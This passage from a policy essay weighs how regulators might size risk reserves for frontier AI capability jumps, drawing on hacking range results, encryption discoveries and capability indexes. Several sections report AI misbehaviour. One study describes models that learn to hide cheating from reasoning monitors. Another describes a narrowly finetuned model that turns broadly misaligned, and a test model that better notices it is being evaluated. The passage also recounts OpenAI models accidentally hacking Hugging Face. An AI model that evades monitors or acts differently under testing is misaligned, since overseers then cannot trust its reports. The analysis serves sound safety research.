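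They think building superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster. Even on a much milder version of this view, no reserve is large enough. If a leap carries a 1% chance per year of catastrophe from unidentified causes, its unknown risk is 1,000 units, a hundred times the 10-unit target.

Collman and colleagues still want each developer to publish an estimate of its total risk, including the risk from unknown causes, "even if that number is itself a guess", and then either stop or explain why it is continuing. They argue that leaving a risk out of a framework amounts to treating it as small enough to ignore. If known risk is 8 units, the target is 10 and nobody has set a reserve, the release passes just as it would with a reserve of zero. A regulator that declines to give a number can avoid this only by blocking the release, which has the same effect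 as a reserve larger than the whole target.

A published number can do harm too. A developer that sets aside 2 units for a leap that carries 1,000 units of risk gets a respectable-looking calculation and permission to proceed. Collman and colleagues expect developers to be under strong pressure to understate their risk, but answer that outsiders can at least criticise a published figure. Westover makes a similar complaint about safety cases, the structured arguments that a developer would submit to outside auditors before a release, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Altman and Brockman's requirement to demonstrate "sufficient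 safeguards" has the same weakness until somebody defines "sufficient".

### Finding hazards before the step

A developer could also try to shrink the unknown risk before it makes the jump, by working out what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a method that combines scenario writing with insurance underwriting. They divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Their method is meant to move catastrophes out of the first group.

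They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. For car accidents, an insurer can estimate both from past claims. For AI, nobody can estimate how large the losses might be without some idea of what could happen, and relying on past events would leave out everything that hasn't happened yet.

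Carpenter and colleagues take their example from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, so an insurer could work out which of the buildings and workers it covered would be affected. For AI, one group would write similar scenarios, underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results before the process repeated. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should also keep people from assessing scenarios they wrote themselves. Their mathematical model suggests that this process gives better estimates than past events alone, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove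 the deepest uncertainty.

They do not discuss reserves, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of the reserve a regulator could remove. Take a model with 6 units of known risk and a reserve of 4. The writers describe several new hazards, and the underwriters estimate their combined risk at 1.5 units. Known risk rises to 7.5, and the regulator could lower the reserve to 2.5, which keeps the total at 10. The developer gains no room for additional risk until it reduces a hazard. If new safeguards cut the risk from the new hazards from 1.5 units to 0.5, the total falls to 9.

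Even this reduction assumes that 4 units was the right reserve. If the writers found 1.5 units of risk in a month, the true unknown risk may have been much higher than 4. A regulator could check by asking two teams to list hazards separately and then comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 12 hazards and the other lists 10.

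| Hazards on both lists | Estimated total (12 × 10 ÷ overlap) | Named so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The regulator would have some grounds for reducing the reserve if the overlap were 6, but should probably increase it if the overlap were 2, even though the teams would have named more hazards. The estimate is likely to be too low in both cases, because two teams with similar training will think of and miss the same hazards. It also counts all hazards equally, and one missing hazard could matter more than all the others.

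The underwriters' figures also need caution, because underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. A newly imagined hazard may therefore move from unknown to underappreciated. A regulator could charge a cautious default for each new hazard until the developer has tested for it, as with the hazard classes that developer B skipped.

Scenario writing is also easier for a small step. For a slightly better model, writers can start from what the current one does and ask what would change. For a ninefold jump, they first have to guess which abilities the model will have, and they will leave out any hazard that depends on an ability they didn't guess. A regulator should therefore expect scenario writing to justify a smaller percentage cut in the reserve for a large jump than for a small one.

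## Do capability jumps bring new kinds of hazard?

The additive rule suits capability jumps that bring new hazard classes, and the example for it assumed that half of all jumps do. But a jump could also make a familiar hazard much worse than its rating. Suppose a developer rates cyberattacks at 3 units of risk, and a jump raises the true figure to 9. The developer is 6 units short, but it can discover this by testing how well the new model hacks. If the jump instead brings a 6-unit hazard that isn't on the developer's list, the shortfall is the same, but none of the planned tests will reveal it.

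### Sudden abilities in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), is an early source of the worry about surprises. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no two- and three-digit arithmetic right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way.

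Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% (0.5⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵). When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size.

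The reply explains the arithmetic, but a smooth gain in the underlying skill can still produce a sudden gain in danger, because an attacker also gains nothing from completing only some of the steps, as in the earlier example of the ten-step attack. However, a tester who measures the underlying skill might see the danger coming.

Later attempts at such forecasts have had limited success. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task to see how soon the ability would appear. In some cases they could tell whether a model with up to four times the compute would have it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time, and that minor changes to an experiment could alter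 the trend completely. Anthropic had already dropped its sixfold safety buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

All of these methods start from a test of the ability in question. They can help a developer correct a hacking rating that is too low, but they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Anthropic's hazard lists in 2023 and 2026

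Anthropic has published and revised its list of catastrophic hazards since September 2023. If capability jumps often brought new classes of hazard, later versions of the list should include hazards the company had not foreseen.

| Hazard | September 2023 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Named, with radiological and nuclear weapons | Separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons | Old class, divided by severity |
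| Cyberattacks | Named | No threshold | Removed |
| Models that copy themselves and survive without help | Trigger for level 3 | No threshold | Removed |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Described in general terms | Threshold | Old class, in more detail |
| Automated AI research | Early guess for level 4 | Threshold | Old class, now formal |
| Automated research in other fields that upsets the balance of power | Full automation of science mentioned as a possible higher level | Part of the same threshold | Partly new |

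Most of the apparent additions restate something in the original policy. The 2026 threshold for misalignment covers AI systems inside a company that manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence on whether those successors are safe. In 2023 Anthropic had already suggested that developers of level 4 models watch for attempts to change training runs, and warned that such a model might undermine its own evaluation. The threshold for novel weapons covers a model that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the original policy also mentioned "new methods of attack".

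The best candidate for a new class of hazard is the last row, where fast automated research in energy, robotics or weapons disrupts international security. This could happen even if nobody misuses the model and the model isn't misaligned. However, Anthropic had already acknowledged harm of this general kind in its 2023 policy. It described broader social effects as important, but limited the policy to damage that a model causes directly.

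The removals matter for a reserve too. Anthropic demoted self-replication in 2024 because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described required level 3 safeguards, so it had rated that hazard too high. The 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although models' hacking ability was rising quickly by then. Anthropic still tests for this ability, but anyone who calculated known risk by adding up the policy's thresholds would leave it out.

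The two lists also use different standards. In 2023 a catastrophe meant, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By 2026 the examples were existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so a hazard could drop off the list without becoming less likely.

A stable list doesn't show that new hazards are rare either, because companies may not be looking for them. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve developers they reviewed monitored only two to four areas of risk, and that most gave no reasons for leaving others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a hazard, one of which is that it must be measurable, and a hazard that nobody has identified can't be measured. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It promised instead to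 reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic could add hazards during those reviews, but the promise doesn't include a method for finding them.

### Attacks on computer networks

Hacking is the clearest case of a listed hazard that grew with a jump. The autonomy tests that Anthropic proposed in 2023 suggest what seemed worrying then. In one, a model had to write a program that would spread to machines with passwords such as "password". Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt.

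The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tracked hacking ability since the same year. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In one range, *The Last Ones*, a model attacks a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

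| Model | Cyber range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
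| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system, so it built harder ranges. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers of one range, Zero Energy, modelled likely threats, reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in. The institute expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). But the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes the designers had not planned. The quickest run cost an estimated $50.

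The range was still easier than a real target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But none of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same range. Separate tests support the result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

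OpenAI had also anticipated this level of ability in its framework, which gives a "Critical" rating only to models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra reached that level by September. Anthropic had guessed in 2023 that AI might one day become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks. Developers had therefore foreseen both the hazard and how severe it could become. The institute misjudged the timing, and a reserve for underrated hazards would cover that kind of mistake.

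The same is probably true of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. Anthropic's 2023 warning about escapes during internal use covers this accident too. OpenAI's admission suggests that it had underestimated its models, overestimated its controls, or both.

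### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, not programming mistakes, and according to the announcement they "have always existed". The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

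The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, in a notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Since neither company has named the affected algorithms, outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

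Neither version of Anthropic's policy names codebreaking. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed mostly cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, and the review does not list codebreaking as a separate area. A company could count it as a form of cyberattack. It might also fall under the 2026 threshold for automated research, which covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security. But Anthropic decided to focus its evaluations for that threshold on AI research for now, so a model could have become an excellent codebreaker without getting closer to the threshold as the company measured it.

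Whether this is a new hazard class depends on how finely a regulator divides the existing ones. The case for treating it separately is that it works differently from an ordinary attack. A hacker usually exploits a mistake in one program, which the program's maker can correct. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find such mistakes in encryption software. A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm affects every program that uses it, however carefully the program was written, and the only lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere. A cyber range wouldn't detect a model's ability to find such flaws, because a model can take over a network without breaking a cipher.

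On the other hand, cryptographers have long prepared for the same harm from another cause. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and the US standards agency, NIST, had already approved replacements that the new findings do not affect. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said he thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its algorithms and could test the new ones. A regulator looking for hazards that AI developers' lists omit, as they did this one, could start by asking what people in other fields are already preparing for.

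### Misalignment without a capability jump

Some surprises have come from how developers train models, without a capability jump. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, released the year before, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. This suggests the model had learned something about harmful intent, not just how to write bad code.

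A later study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. That is a third the size of the largest GPT-2, from 2019, although the newer model was much better trained. Researchers could therefore have found the problem in far weaker models than the ones they were worried about, but they hadn't run the experiment.

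Existing frameworks already covered misaligned models, but not this cause of misalignment. In 2023 Anthropic warned that models might act against their designers' intentions because of imperfect training methods, and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. It did not anticipate that a customer might accidentally misalign a model while teaching it a narrow skill. But a misaligned model can cause harm in the same ways whatever the cause of its misalignment. The finding therefore gives a developer reason to raise its estimate for sabotage, especially if it lets customers train its models, but doesn't add a new class of hazard.

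Training can also hide a problem from the developer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model penalised for writing about cheating in the reasoning it produces before answering can learn to cheat without writing about it.

Suppose a developer accidentally applies such a penalty in one training run, and the model's reasoning then openly mentions cheating half as often. If the developer measures cheating by reading that reasoning, they will conclude that the model has improved, even if it cheats as often as before. Like the change to the shuttle's foam insulation, this mistake would add risk without adding capability. A reserve that grows only with capability jumps would not account for such errors, which can happen in any training run.

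### Closer searches, wider use and new tools

When a hazard appears soon after a capability jump, the jump may not be the cause. People examine new models more closely than old ones, so they find more hazards.

The encryption findings show how much the search matters. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company developed with Mythos Preview and published on 28 July, more than three months after it announced the model. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. This attack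 was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but still far from practical. Neither attack affected any system in use.

At first the model declined to attempt the AES problem on the grounds that improvement was impossible. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for original ideas and repeatedly stopped it from switching to easier targets. Each attack cost about $100,000 to develop. After these successes, Anthropic broadened its search and found attacks on weakened forms of other ciphers. A developer that had spent $1,000 and accepted the model's first answer would have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of work.

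Measuring how much the jump contributed would require giving an older model the same budget and encouragement, and Anthropic does not report such a comparison. It does say that models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so ability had clearly grown, but Anthropic's own effort had grown too. The results on Zero Energy are better evidence that a jump can matter, because the institute tested the older and newer models on the same network.

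Wider use can also expose an existing hazard. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it. A billion customer requests would produce about a thousand cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce the dangerous behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how the model will behave over up to a thousand times as many requests. This method works for behaviour that testers have already defined, so it can correct ratings that are too low but doesn't identify unlisted hazards.

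A model's ability can also rise between releases. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges at the time. The rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first version had never finished Cooling Tower. The institute also found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more computing per attempt, up to the test's limit, and expected further gains beyond it. A customer with a larger budget might get more dangerous results from the same model than the testers did. A rule that counts only new models would miss both kinds of increase.

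### Unlisted hazards or low ratings

The evidence since 2023 is stronger for a reserve against known hazards that developers underestimated than for one against unknown classes of hazard. Developers had named hacking, escape and misalignment in advance but misjudged how soon, how easily or from what cause each would appear. Codebreaking is the only plausible new class among these cases, and a broad enough definition of cyberattack would include it. The two space shuttle losses also came from dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated.

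But the sample is small. Suppose there have been four jumps since 2023 and none brought a new class of hazard. If half of all jumps brought one, the chance of this would be 1 in 16, so the rate assumed in the additive example looks too high. If one jump in five did, the chance would be 41% (0.8⁴). Counting codebreaking as a new class would make the observed rate one in four. The record is therefore some evidence against frequent new classes, but almost none against occasional ones.

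The record also leans towards known hazards for two reasons unrelated to safety. First, a class such as "models acting against their designers' intentions" is so broad that almost any accident will fit it afterwards. Second, a hazard that nobody has noticed can't appear in the record. Nuclear power had run for more than two decades before Three Mile Island showed how much the main risk assessment had left out. Frontier AI has a much shorter history, and many of its most capable models have been in use for only months.

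The two kinds of error need different formulas. If a jump can leave every listed rating too low by a third, the true figure is 1.5 times the rating, so the reserve has to be half of known risk. That is 4 units for a developer that reports 8, and 1 unit for a developer that has assessed the same hazards and reports 2. The risk from an unlisted class doesn't scale with known risk in this way, so a fixed reserve suits it better. With 1 unit reserved for unlisted classes and half of known risk reserved for low ratings, a 10-unit target allows 6 units of known risk, because 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.

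A developer can reduce the larger part of that reserve by repeating its tests on the new model with a serious budget, since a new rating should be more accurate than one carried over from an older model. Repeating the tests can't reduce the allowance for unlisted classes of hazard in the same way, because the tests mostly cover hazards already on the list.

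## Can the size of a jump be measured before release?

If part of the reserve is to grow with capability jumps, a regulator needs to know the size of each jump before the developer releases the model. Four measures are in use, and they become available at different stages.

| Measure | What it counts | When a developer can first know it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Training computation, adjusted for better methods | While planning the model, as a forecast |
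| Perplexity | Errors in predicting text | During pretraining, the first stage of training |
| Capability index | Scores on many tests | After the later stages of training |
| Task time horizon | Length of the tasks a model can complete | After the later stages of training |

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency gained from better methods. A developer can plan the amount of computation, but the efficiency gain depends on the task used to measure it. Suppose a new method needs a third of the computation to predict text equally well, but only a tenth to reach the same score in mathematics. If the developer also triples the computation, effective compute rises ninefold measured by text prediction and thirtyfold measured by mathematics. A rule that adds 1 unit of reserve per doubling of effective compute would add 3.2 units in the first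 case and 4.9 in the second.

The amount of computation used in training is easier to check, but it has become a poor guide to capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced models, just as developers were turning to other methods. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's and New York's laws. Some of the models below that threshold were the most capable of their time.

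Even a correct figure for effective compute would not measure the size of a jump in ability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a model that can match an older one with a tenth of the computation is not ten times as capable when it uses the same amount.

### Perplexity and Kaplan's objections

A model that gives each correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki favours the measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests. It can also be calculated before reinforcement learning begins. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, which would be its most important advantage for a reserve against unidentified hazards.

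Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His figures combine the losses OpenAI published for four of its models with those models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is 22 points on the index, and the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is 10. But a reserve proportional to the fall in loss would be 14 times larger for GPT-4.5 than for o3. Loss and index scores also diverged at Anthropic, where three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

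Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. It can change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or use test text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product may be just as good. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a developer that trains its model to predict several words at once is hiding something or doing ordinary research.

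The third objection is that if a regulator limited loss, developers would put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models. A reserve tied to loss would give them the same incentive. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because badly designed reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores. He compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this result preliminary, and the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

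Loss is also hard to compare between companies, since OpenAI measures it on its own code, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test text. Even within one company, loss and other measures can disagree about the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but that capability scores had not sped up to match. By contrast, Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a regulator relying on loss would have seen almost no jump.

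### Capability indexes and time horizons

The best-known capability index comes from Epoch AI, a research group. It merges dozens of tests using item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare people who have sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the test's difficulty scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%. Fitting C, D and α to all the known scores makes two models comparable even if they share few tests.

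The size of a unit is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores about 150 on the current one. This is harmless, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two jumps. The choice of σ matters more. Under this curve, a rise from 88% to 98% counts for almost five times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. Under a straight line the two would count equally, and Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data just as well. He accepts that the choice has little effect on the long-term trend. But it can change the relative sizes of individual jumps, and a reserve would depend on those sizes.

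METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula, but replaces difficulty with the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. METR put the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the growth is exponential partly because people take many times longer as a task becomes harder for them.

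Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Lewis offers another explanation, which he admits is far from proven. Testers began using multi-step problems at about the same time, which separate reasoning models more sharply than the older tests did. That change in testing could have produced both accelerations.

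### Order without distance

Lewis concludes that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every unit is the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees equals a rise from 30 to 40. Scores on a mathematics test don't form an interval scale. A pupil who gets 6 answers out of 10 right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better.

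He argues that a test result has to reflect the skill tested, such as answering coding questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as usefulness as a programmer. Loose links are enough to show which of two models is better, but both links have to be almost exact to show how much better. A statistician can make the first link exact by keeping only tests that separate models equally sharply, but the result then measures skill at answering questions rather than usefulness. Without assumptions about the shape of the curve, the results show only the order of the models.

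Suppose three models have time horizons of 1, 2 and 8 hours. The second jump is six times the first in hours, but twice the first in doublings. A regulator starts with a reserve of 1 unit, adds 1 for the first jump and adds a proportional amount for the second. The reserve is then 8 units if the regulator measures jumps in hours and 4 if it measures them in doublings. With a 10-unit target, the developer may carry 2 units of known risk in the first case and 6 in the second. Both calculations use the same measurements, which can't be used to tell which scale is right. If Lewis is correct, "twice the jump, twice the reserve" has no meaning until somebody chooses a scale.

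A rule with ranked classes avoids this. A regulator might reserve 2 units for a model that is no more capable than one already assessed, 4 for a model that is ahead on some measures, and 6 for one that is ahead on all of them. Stretching a scale can't move a model from one class to another. The regulator still has to choose the amounts by judgement, but no longer presents them as derived from a measurement. Anthropic already makes this kind of ranked judgement. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview.

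The top class would contain both slight advances and enormous ones. To divide it, the regulator would have to rank the jumps as well as the models. Lewis thinks people can do this roughly, just as they can tell that the United States and North Korea differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. Anthropic's figures for its recent models are a partial test of this.

| Step | Fall in loss | Rise in index |
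|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 0.005 | 2.8 |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 0.006 | 2.0 |
| Fable 5.2 to an unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The first three steps rank in opposite orders on the two measures, but the last step is the largest on both. A separate class for exceptional jumps therefore looks feasible, while finer divisions would depend on which measure the regulator picked.

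### Predicting hazard without measuring capability

A regulator may not need to measure capability if an index predicts hazard. Lewis himself observes that football analysts can find statistics that predict wins without settling what makes a good footballer. Uneven spacing on the index doesn't matter for this purpose, because the regulator fits a curve that converts index points into risk, and the curve corrects for the unevenness.

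Fitting a curve that relates the size of a jump to its unexpected risk requires data on past jumps. Suppose a 2-point jump carried half a unit of unexpected risk and a 4-point jump carried 1 unit. A straight line through both observations predicts 2 units for an 8-point jump, while a curve that doubles every 2 points also fits both and predicts 4. With only a handful of large jumps on record, a regulator can't tell which prediction is right, and it most needs to predict the risk from the largest jumps. The record also omits any surprises that nobody has noticed yet.

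General scores may predict some hazards much better than others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. A jump on an index full of coding tests is therefore a better reason to re-examine hacking than to re-examine help with biological weapons. Higher general scores could even go with less misalignment, if the falling scores in Kaplan's comparison are a reliable sign.

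A developer can measure a known hazard more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes an assessment in which novices try to carry out a simulated series of steps towards a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is a far better basis for rating that hazard than a general index. But for hazards that aren't on the list, a regulator has only general measures, which are at best weakly related to danger.

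### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch's index and has published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany them. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was about 1 point above it, within the normal error.

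These are distances from a trend, but a reserve should depend on the distance from the last fully assessed model. The trend alone would have added 2.3 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Adding that to Mythos Preview's distance from the trend gives a jump of about 8 points, if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a matching result, with scores of about 153 and 161 read off Anthropic's chart. On the same assumption, Opus 4.7 was 3.6 points above Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's jump is therefore nearly six times as large as Opus 4.7's when measured from the trend, but only a little over twice as large when measured from Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview counts as the last fully assessed model, Opus 4.7 was not a jump, since Anthropic conceded that it was weaker (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*,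 2026).

Other measures of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview give very different sizes.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | About 153 | About 161 | Up 5% |
| Time horizon, converted from the index | About 12 hours | About 87 hours | Seven times as long |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step hacking test | 16 | 22 | Up 38% |
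| Full completions of that test | None | 3 of 10 | No ratio exists |

The 87 hours in the second row is an estimate from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, not a measurement, and it assumes that time horizons keep rising in step with the index. The table still shows how much the choice of unit matters, because the same 8-point jump can be described as a 5% increase or a sevenfold one.

The 8-point figure is uncertain too. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal tests, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch's public ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less precise. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch had not released a score for the model, so there were only outside estimates. One attempt to convert Anthropic's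 figure to the public scale gave a smaller jump, but nobody seems to have checked the conversion.

Anthropic's figures clearly showed that something unusual had happened, and the hacking results supported this. The index was therefore good enough to put Mythos Preview in a higher class than Opus 4.7, but not to show whether the reserve should be two or six times as large.

The case also shows that setting the reserve before training is risky. A forecast from the trend would have put Mythos Preview 5.8 points too low. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the difference to the model's extra size, which Anthropic knew in advance. But Anthropic also credited advances in human research that it would not describe publicly. A regulator could set a provisional reserve from the developer's plans, then revise it once somebody has tested the finished model.

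### How to make a jump look small

Developers usually want their new models to look impressive, but a reserve that grew with the capability jump would give them a reason to understate the jump when they report to the regulator.

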